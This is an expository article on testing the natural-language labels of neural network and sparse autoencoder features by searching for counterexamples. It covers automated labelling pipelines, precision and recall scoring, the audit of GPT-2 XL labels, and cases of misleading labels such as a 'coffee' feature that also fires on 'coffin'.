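# Testing explanations of neural network features by searching for counterexamples

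## Feature explanations and the idea of testing them like software

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers often pick a single number inside a network, look at the texts that increase it, and describe in a few words what those texts share, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". The number is called a feature, and the description is its label. Researchers have labelled millions of features, mostly by having one language model describe the features of another.

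A feature's label can be tested as a prediction of when the feature will be active. If a feature tracks days of the week, it should be active where a text mentions one and inactive everywhere else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked this for a feature in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4, a much larger model, had given the feature that label. The feature was active in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but inactive on the word "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, even though the sentence mentioned no day.

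Thursday and Philadelphia are both counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the label's prediction fails, but they show different faults in the label. Thursday is a missed firing because it fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, so the label is too broad. Philadelphia activates the feature without fitting the label, which makes it an unexpected firing and means the label is too narrow or names the wrong property.

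Huang and colleagues drew 300 features at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best-scoring labels, about the top 0.6% of the network. Even in this group, a feature was active on average on 64% of the test inputs that fitted its label, and only half of the inputs that activated it fitted the label. It is easy to see that Philadelphia is not a weekday once someone has found the sentence, but it is harder to find that sentence or to know what to conclude when a long search finds nothing.

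### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, inside the part of the layer that processes each token separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) follows the convention that a neuron has fired when its value is positive.

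A single neuron often responds to several subjects with nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The concepts interfere only a little because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

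A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Take the list of activations at one token and call it $x$. The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_F(x)$. Each value is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

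$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_F(x)\,d_F$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the feature values, so the SAE learns to reconstruct $x$ with few active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

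A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. It doesn't reward features for matching concepts people have words for, so they may not match any. The features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but even an interpretable feature may not fit a word exactly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. If it were labeled "apostrophes", the feature would never fire where the label didn't predict it, but it would regularly fail to fire where the label did.

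### How a label gets written and scored

No one can read through 34 million features by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI established this approach, called automated interpretation, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues later built a cheaper, open version for SAEs, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025).

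The pipeline starts by running the model over a broad sample of text and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, mostly from the web. In one SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features were never active on this sample, so the pipeline could not label them.

The choice of examples also affects the quality of an explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through a model and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and compared different ways of selecting them. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths added "buff", "buffs" and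 the television character Buffy to the label, and its accuracy at telling active from inactive text rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the mixed sample gave a confused label about prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Using only the strongest examples can therefore miss a feature's weaker uses, but including weaker examples can obscure its main pattern.

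A language model, the explainer, then reads the snippets with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features. The feature is active in every snippet the explainer sees, so its only evidence of where the concept stops is the unmarked words in those snippets. This can easily lead to labels that are too broad.

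In the last step, Bills and colleagues scored each label by simulation. A second copy of GPT-4 read only the label and a text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even the good scores came from a mix of top-activating and random texts, which seldom includes inputs that would expose firings that the label fails to predict. According to the original paper's credits, Leo Gao "first noticed explanations were overly broad". The team also found that it could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the label based on the results, so the idea of testing labels with counterexamples dates back to the original pipeline.

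Detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues favour, is less demanding. The scoring model reads the label and a handful of whole snippets, and judges whether each snippet would activate the feature. The label then works as a classifier whose mistakes can be counted. In their main tests each label faced 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, and the median score was about 0.74, against 0.51 for random labels. Detection is also cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost about $590, while even the faster form of simulation cost $3,600.

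The weak part of the test is its inactive half, which uses random snippets. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrated this in a 2024 blog post with a feature that is active on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but its score barely drops because random inactive snippets rarely contain "stop" at all. A label that mentioned only "don't" would be too narrow, and its score would drop because it misses the active snippets with "won't". Random sampling therefore exposes labels that are too narrow but rarely those that are too broad. Other reasons for caution include that some aggregate scores are about as high on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

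### Where people meet these labels

Most people who use labels look features up and never run a pipeline themselves. The main public directory is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin. It covers models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others. Users can search more than 50 million features and other internal directions by the wording of their explanations, and anyone can download the labels in bulk. Each feature has a page with its label, its strongest examples and a box for trying out new text. A visitor who chooses to look for a counterexample can use the box to do so in seconds.

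A feature can get a new label without any change to the network. Neuronpedia's *fall update* of November 2025 announced new labels for many Gemma features after its team rewrote the explainer's instructions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) call many of the labelling settings "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt and the data given to the explainer. They add that scoring costs even more than labelling when a frontier model does the work. They also describe a newer method, in which a model trained to translate activations into English is given a feature's direction but no example texts. It sometimes produces a sensible label but can also confabulate, and they say they do not know why it works when it does.

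Researchers then build on the ready-made labels, with varying degrees of trust. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features that had seemed to carry information about the quality of summaries. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them, all written by one small model from top-activating examples, and most described things unrelated to judging text, such as numbers and code. The features may really be about those things, or the labels may have missed their role, and the labels alone can't show which. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that such labels can be too broad, but its classifiers, given only the label text, sorted features into categories derived from their activations better than chance, so the labels are not just noise. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use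 tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own, which seems about right given that no one has looked for counterexamples to them.

### Falsifiable claims

The call to test explanations by trying to refute them is older than SAEs. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and asked for claims that a definite result could contradict. One of their examples concerned feature-selective neurons, which respond selectively to one kind of thing. The weakest version of the claim, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of" network function, is unfalsifiable because it is unclear what result would contradict it. The strong version would be contradicted if silencing curve-selective neurons didn't lower accuracy on round objects, since it implies that accuracy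 should fall, and fall further when the silenced neurons are more selective.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) renews the demand and gives a toy example of why more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose that in a collection of texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron active on all of them could be labelled "doctor" or "male", and both labels would score perfectly on any number of texts from that collection. Only an unusual input, such as a woman who is a doctor, can distinguish the two. Sampling from the collection won't produce such an input, so someone has to search for one.

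Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, treat a feature description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A few selected activating examples count as weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen text, both where the feature is active and where it is inactive, count as moderate evidence. Stronger support requires counterexample searches and hard negatives, which are inputs close to the labelled concept but outside it. A label that a model wrote from top-activating examples therefore has only weak support until someone tests it.

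### The label as a specification

Even if a feature's label is falsifiable, researchers still need a way to find an input that falsifies it. Software engineers have long faced a similar problem when checking a program against its specification, a written statement of what the program should do, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. In this analogy, the label corresponds to the specification and the feature to the program. Running a test means feeding the network a text and reading the feature's value. The test fails if the value disagrees with the label.

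When a program fails a test, engineers normally keep the specification and repair the program, but when a feature fails, its label is usually the part that needs fixing. The label serves as the specification, and it was written after training had already produced the feature. Nobody designed the feature to track days of the week, so its response to Philadelphia is no more a malfunction than its response to Wednesday. A closer comparison is probably a programmer who inherits undocumented code, writes down what it seems to do, and tests those notes against the code.

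A failed test can have two causes other than a poorly chosen label. The test itself may be bad, for instance because a language model wrote a sentence that doesn't fit the label it was meant to illustrate. Or no short label may fit because the feature mixes several things, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged in its method from the start. Labels can also be ambiguous, and there is no equivalent of the client whom software engineers can often ask to clarify a specification. Huang and colleagues, for example, quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it covers the question mark.

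### Borrowed methods, and one borrowed word

A test oracle determines what the correct result of a test should be. For a feature, the actual result is a number that can be read directly from the network. The expected result depends on whether the text fits the label, which takes judgement, and most pipelines leave that judgement to a language model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then checked its test sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most of the errors concerned spelling, which a simple program could judge instead.

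Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a program, so it can be used when there is no oracle. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. This is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how results should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the idea to explanations of a model's predictions. If an explanation ranks an input variable as important, altering that variable should change the prediction, and if it doesn't, the explanation is suspect. For the weekday label, one relation would be that replacing "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in the same sentence leaves the feature active. The two sentences from Huang and colleagues differ in much more than the day, so they refute the label but don't show what kept the feature from activating, which a pair differing only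 in the day could show.

Fuzzing means running a system on many automatically mutated inputs to try to make it fail, often using results from earlier runs to choose the next mutations. Fuzzing a feature would mean scrambling and splicing thousands of texts and checking whether the feature activates where its label predicts it won't.

In counterexample generation, a person or language model that knows the proposed explanation deliberately writes inputs to contradict it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to test features that supposedly detect reasoning. The language model writes text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and rewords reasoning text to prevent activation. Each text is then run through the network to measure the feature's actual activation.

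The literature on feature labels already uses the word "fuzzing" in a different sense. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing is a scoring task similar to detection. The scoring model reads the label and some snippets with certain tokens highlighted, some of them deliberately wrong, and judges whether the highlights mark the right tokens. EleutherAI chose the name because the task exposes specific weaknesses, as fuzzing does in software. One label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on this task but only 0.43 on detection, which suggests that it described the right kind of word but included too little about the context in which the feature fires.

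The task never runs the network under study on altered text. It uses snippets from the existing collection and changes only the highlights, so it cannot find an unexpected firing that the collection does not already contain. "Highlight scoring" would be a safer name than "fuzzing". EleutherAI's proposals for future work were closer to fuzzing in the software sense. It suggested replacing active tokens with synonyms that leave the feature inactive, and having a language model rewrite the context around them.

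## What would refute an explanation

Nobody can search for a counterexample to "color-related words" without first deciding which words are related to color. Huang and colleagues settle this by treating a label as a set of strings. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002", since that phrase refers to a year in the range. If $E$ is the label, $[\![E]\!]$ its set and $a(q)$ the feature's value on a string $q$, the label amounts to this claim about every $q$ in the test:

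$$a(q) > 0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ q \in [\![E]\!]$$

The feature should be active on every member of the set and on nothing else, so a missed firing or an unexpected one refutes the explanation. Huang and colleagues call these Type I and Type II errors.

The sets are infinite, because there are endless ways to refer to a year, so a test can only use a sample. To look for missed firings, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and write a sentence around each. To look for unexpected firings, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the label.

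### Precision and recall

Two fractions summarize the results:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{strings that fit the label and activate the feature}}{\text{strings that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{strings that fit the label and activate the feature}}{\text{strings that activate the feature}}$$

Missed firings lower precision and unexpected firings lower recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

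*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the label "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is 0.5, because it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat.

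Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that predicts the feature, so a false positive occurs when the label predicts activation but the feature doesn't fire. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) treat the feature as a classifier that detects the concept, so a false positive occurs when the feature fires without the concept. Precision and recall are therefore swapped between the two papers. Templeton and colleagues use a different pair of terms, including "specificity", which has another meaning in medical statistics.

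| Question | Huang and colleagues | Puri and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the text that fits the label activates the feature? | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| How much of the text that activates the feature fits the label? | recall | precision | specificity |

### The audit of GPT-2 XL

The best-known use of these measures is the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL by Huang and colleagues. It tested labels that the first automated pipeline produced for a small model from 2019, so its results don't estimate the quality of current labels. For 300 highly scored labels, mean precision was 0.64, mean recall was 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0.00, so the real labels did carry information. Precision was higher for labels about the form of words, such as spelling (0.78), than for all other labels (0.62).

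Among 100 labels with unexpected firings, at least six involved opposites of the labelled concept. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the team wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a "negligible" and a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about as strongly to the big changes as to the small ones. In most cases, though, the unexpected inputs were unrelated to the label but had something in common with each other, as expected of a neuron that responds to several subjects.

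The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1 across 300 labels, all with original scores between 0.8 and 1. Among these high-scoring labels, the original score did not help identify the accurate ones. It may still separate good labels from terrible ones, because such a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

### How a false label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an invented neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The original score used ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", where the label is right. The error can show only if one of the random five contains "2001". If 0.01% of texts do, the chance is

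$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^5 \approx 5 \times 0.0001 = 0.0005$$

or about 0.05%. In the other 1,999 of every 2,000 scoring runs, the false label gets a perfect score. Adding random texts helps very slowly, since it would take about 6,900 of them to have an even chance of including a single "2001". Drawing test strings from the label's own set exposes the error at once, because half of them would be "2001" and precision would come out at 0.5.

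Half of the texts in any top-and-random sample activate the feature strongly, so a score computed on the sample behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason highly scored labels did badly in the audit.

According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was too expensive, so the team used labels that a program can write and check. The program takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one position at a time, to see which ones matter. The result is a pattern of tokens with wildcards. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the feature nearly always activated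 where the pattern matched, but the pattern missed much of what the feature responds to. Such patterns are unambiguous, but they can only express simple regularities.

### What counts as a counterexample

Whether a given text refutes a label depends on several choices, and most published labels leave them open.

Whether a text refutes an explanation depends partly on how active a feature must be to count as firing. Huang and colleagues count any value above zero. A higher threshold excludes weak firings on texts that don't fit the explanation, but it also turns weak activations on texts that do fit into missed firings. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it is hard to find one threshold that works for all neurons. Puri and colleagues avoid choosing one by averaging precision over every possible threshold, which is reasonable for comparing explanations but doesn't determine whether any single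 text is a counterexample.

The second choice is where in the text to look for activation. The audit used only the highest activation among the tokens of the test string to decide the result. Suppose a feature labelled "days of the week" is active on the word "on" in "on Thursday" and inactive on "Thursday". The label is right for the sentence as a whole, but checking each token gives both a missed firing and an unexpected one.

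The range of inputs also matters. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on code that divided by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The label "typos" would therefore be wrong about both the English sentence and the division by zero. "Errors in code" fits all these results, although the team expects that other features cover other kinds of error. The length of the input can matter too. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut activating texts down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, and many features were no longer active on their own examples. They kept only features that stayed active on at least 90% of the shortened texts and had at least 15 examples in two million tokens, which excluded 51% to 79% of features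 in large autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. A tester who writes short sentences could mistake a feature's sensitivity to length for a fault in its label.

Some labels also have borderline members. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". One, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Huang and colleagues dropped ambiguous sentences from their tests. Puri and colleagues have a language model rate each text as not expressing, partly expressing or clearly expressing the concept, and they discard the middle group. Judges disagree most on that group. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on 93% of the texts without the concept but on only 45% of the partial cases. Dropping the partial cases makes the scores more reliable, but it probably also inflates them, because a label that is slightly too broad goes wrong in just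 those cases.

### Two defences of a failing label

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful". Their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to the bridge itself and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist sights. When Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, the strong ones fit the labels closely and the weak ones less so. The largest activations also influence the model's behaviour most, and the team could round small ones down to zero without making the reconstruction much worse.

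Raising the threshold is a fair answer to a faint unexpected firing. It doesn't help with missed firings, since it can only produce more of them, or with the "small or minor changes" neuron, which responded strongly to the opposite of its label. The threshold also has to be fixed before the test, because raising it afterwards could explain away most unexpected firings.

The other defence is that labels are only hypotheses, useful for deciding where to look. Huang and colleagues accept that use, provided that people know the error rates before they base decisions on a label. But a hypothesis has to rule something out, and "words related to color" rules out very little until someone specifies which words count. A usable label would therefore include the kind and length of text it covers, the tokens on which the feature should be active, the activation threshold, and how to treat borderline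 cases. It would also specify whether the feature should be active on all of those tokens, only on those tokens, or both.

Huang and colleagues report that a neuron labeled "days of the week" was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the weekdays it missed had no "on" before them. A better label might be "In English sentences, above zero on the name of a weekday or an internet platform directly after 'on', and on no other tokens." This label may also be false, but a single counterexample sentence would be enough to refute it.

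### Labels in a structured language

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, try to build some of this precision into the label itself. Their notation borrows from regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. It has three basic units:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
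- `[:field color:]` matches members of the category, such as "red" and "blue".

A writer can put units in sequence, offer alternatives, mark a unit as optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, a color pattern restricted to political contexts would match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

When GPT-4o mini labelled features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, labels in the notation scored about as well as English ones. They were also more stable and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. When the team relabelled a feature from different samples of its examples, the notation gave an identical label 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0.0% for the English methods. Stability matters for testing because a claim is hard to refute if its wording changes with each sample.

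The team also asked 24 AI experts to read a label, then write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. It then compared the feature's values on these phrases. On 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the notation as with English labels. One English label for "expected to" added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant relied on this when offering "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly, so the extra words had made the label false without anyone noticing.

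Structured explanations still require judgement, because a program can check a symbol but someone has to decide what belongs to a field. The label `[:field musician:]`, used for a feature that responds to famous names such as Taylor Swift, wrongly implies that "guitarist" would also activate it. The notation also doesn't specify whether "fruit" covers "Fruit", or which unit in a two-unit sequence should be active. Short labels can also omit needed context. The label `[:field days of the week:]`, used for a feature that responds to weekdays inside full sentences, led many participants to write a single word, which activated the feature only slightly.

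### When the feature is at fault

Even a carefully scoped label can fit texts that don't activate the feature, because the feature itself may respond inconsistently to similar texts. To distinguish this problem from a badly worded label, Tian and colleagues left the label out of their test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. If the new texts resemble the old ones but don't activate the feature, rewording the label is unlikely to help.

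In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. About 6% of these (82) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the original examples. They gave real activating texts that rating 83% of the time, so poor imitation by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain the failures. The true share of low-sensitivity features could be higher, since the team had already excluded features that didn't activate on shortened text.

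One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, so a general "math" feature may stay inactive where a more specific "algebra" feature is active. "Mathematics" is then a natural label for the general feature but is systematically wrong for those inputs, and the only accurate correction is to list the exceptions.

Labels are also often too broad. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the instructions for generating texts, fewer of the texts activated the features, apparently because some labels were too general. The claim "active on all" is false whether the label is too broad or the feature is patchy. A broad label can be narrowed, but for a patchy feature it is more honest to publish the label together with the feature's sensitivity.

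### Four scores instead of one

Puri and colleagues designed their framework, FADE, to locate the mismatch between a feature and its label. It gives each pair four scores.

Clarity tests whether the label is good enough to produce activating text. A language model writes texts from the label, and the score compares them with ordinary text:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

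Here $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random ordinary text does. The score is 0 when this chance is one half and rises to 1 when it is certain. The absolute value means that a feature that is always less active on its supposed concept than on ordinary text also scores 1. That makes sense for neurons that encode a concept by going negative, but in such a case a high clarity score would hide the feature's failure to fire on the concept.

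Responsiveness makes the same comparison on natural text, between passages that a language model has rated as containing the concept and passages it has rated as lacking it. Purity uses those ratings to check whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept, so it is the score to consult about unexpected firings. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on output. The tester sets the feature to various strengths while the model writes, and records how often the concept turns up. If $R_0$ is that share with the feature at zero and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, the score is

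$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

One feature was labeled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Natural passages that activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is the only one of the four scores that detects this kind of overclaiming. It is low because a model given only the label "belt" writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

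Scores also differ by kind of feature. In Gemma 2 2B, labels for sparse autoencoder features had higher average purity than labels for neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). The autoencoder features were cleaner but harder to name precisely. Clarity was lower still in a larger autoencoder. The framework's results also support the audit's doubts about single scores. Among neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

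### Activation, effect and computation

Faithfulness differs from the other three scores because it tests what a feature does, and a label can be right about what activates a feature but wrong about its effect. Templeton and colleagues note that their tests of the code-error feature on buggy programs show only that it "activates in response" to bugs. To test its effect, they gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its usual maximum, and the model produced an error message. Neither experiment establishes that the model relies on this feature when it reads buggy code without intervention.

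Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly set separate standards of evidence for separate claims. Besides feature descriptions, their scheme covers prediction, control and mechanism:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation on the training data | Accurate prediction on new data, compared with a baseline | Success on other kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leaked answers |
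| Editing the feature controls a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned rival methods, plus tests of robustness and persistence |
| The model uses the feature in its own computation | The feature is active at the right moments | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes of meaning in the input, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |

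Strong evidence in one row doesn't carry over to another. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a model whose internal state is three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the state $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs. The third accounts for the entire difference between the outputs.

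Suppose a feature points along $(1, 1, 0)$ and we copy its value from A into B. B's state becomes $(1, 1, 0)$ and its output rises to 1, exactly as if the model had read A. The feature distinguishes the two inputs, and editing it produces the predicted output. But the third number, which carries the difference in normal operation, hasn't changed, so the edit raised the output through a pathway that the model never uses by itself.

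Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature. If the model has two routes to the same answer, switching off a feature on one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it.

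## Explanations that looked convincing and were wrong

Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion if it passes the usual checks but is wrong about the network. The known cases differ in how hard the fault is to find. Some explanations can be disproved with a single well-chosen word. Others fit one collection of texts but fail on another, and a few fit every input but still overstate what the network has learned.

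### Labels that one more word refutes

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B has the label "references to coffee" on Neuronpedia. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that it was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Both contain the token "coff", and the feature seems to respond to that token whatever the word means.

If a feature that activates on the token "coff" were labeled "coffee", standard scoring would probably not catch the error. If 95 of every 100 texts that activate the feature mention coffee and the other five mention coffins, the label accounts for 95% of them. Random inactive texts can't lower the label's score, because any text containing "coff" would activate the feature and so wouldn't be in the inactive group. A tester who looks at the token can find the error in minutes by listing other words that contain it.

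Ronge and colleagues also steered the feature, which means changing its value while the model writes. They gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued with "coffin". When they pushed the feature strongly in the negative direction, the model used other words instead, such as "casket". It could still write about burials, so the edit had suppressed the spelling "coff". A prompt about breakfast would probably have seemed to confirm the original label, since suppressing "coff" also suppresses "coffee".

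Other labels in the same model had different faults, and a different kind of input exposes each one:

| Label | What the feature did | Input that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Active on "morsel" and "morals" | Words with the same letters |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Active on "exposure" in photography | The same word in another sense |
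| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Active in "cup of poison", inactive on "coffee" alone | A new noun in the same context, and the old noun without it |
| "words related to coffee" | Active only on "frappuccino" and "arabica" among the coffee terms tested | A list of things the label covers |
| "monetary values and financial information" | Most active on the marker that opens every text | The special tokens that most readers never see |
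| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on about 97% of all tokens | Any ordinary text |

A scoring pipeline could have trouble refuting the climate label, even though it looks like the easiest to refute. Detection scoring needs snippets in which the feature is inactive throughout. If a feature is active on 97% of tokens, almost no 32-token snippet will qualify, so the test will have almost no inactive examples. Checking how often a feature is active, before scoring its label, avoids the problem.

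Labels can also imply differences between features that don't exist. Five features in a single layer had labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured all five features on all five lists. If the labels described real differences, each list would activate its own feature the most, but only two of the five lists did. Most of these features do respond to coffee, so the error is in the added words, such as "cultural significance". Finding it requires testing neighbouring features on the same inputs, not checking each label separately.

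These cases were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate. Ronge and colleagues also found labels that held up well, including "mentions of coffee and related terms", whose feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation also rose steadily across four sets of sentences increasingly related to coffee. But a user who sees only the two coffee labels can't tell which feature responds to coffee and which responds to four letters. More abstract labels carry the same risk, since a "reasoning" feature may respond only to phrases common in reasoning.

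### One neuron, several collections of text

It is hard to notice when a whole collection of texts lacks the inputs that would refute a label. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They compared the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of four text collections. The top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another collection suggested a different one. The neuron encoded something far more complex than either concept.

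"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to two causes. Common text collections cover only narrow slices of the sentences possible in English, and sentences with similar content tend to lie close together in BERT's internal space.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Each sentence is a point $(x, y)$, and the neuron's value is $x + y$. In a collection of medical questions, sentences about allergies lie near $(3, 0)$ and sentences about fractures near $(1, 1)$. Their values are about 3 and 2, so all the top sentences concern allergies. In a collection of novels, sea voyages lie near $(0, 4)$ and weddings near $(1, 0)$, so all the top sentences concern sea voyages. A person who reads only the medical questions will label the neuron "allergies", while a person who reads only the novels will label it "sea voyages". Each list looks convincingly uniform only because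 one cluster in that collection happens to lie farthest along the direction the neuron measures.

The usual check, testing a label on new text, doesn't help if the new text comes from the same collection. With more medical questions, the neuron's top sentences will include more about allergies and none about sea voyages. The neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" posed the same problem, but here the missing inputs are easy to get. Running the neuron on a second collection and reading its top sentences again would expose the faulty label, because the neuron would fire on sentences the label doesn't predict. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets.

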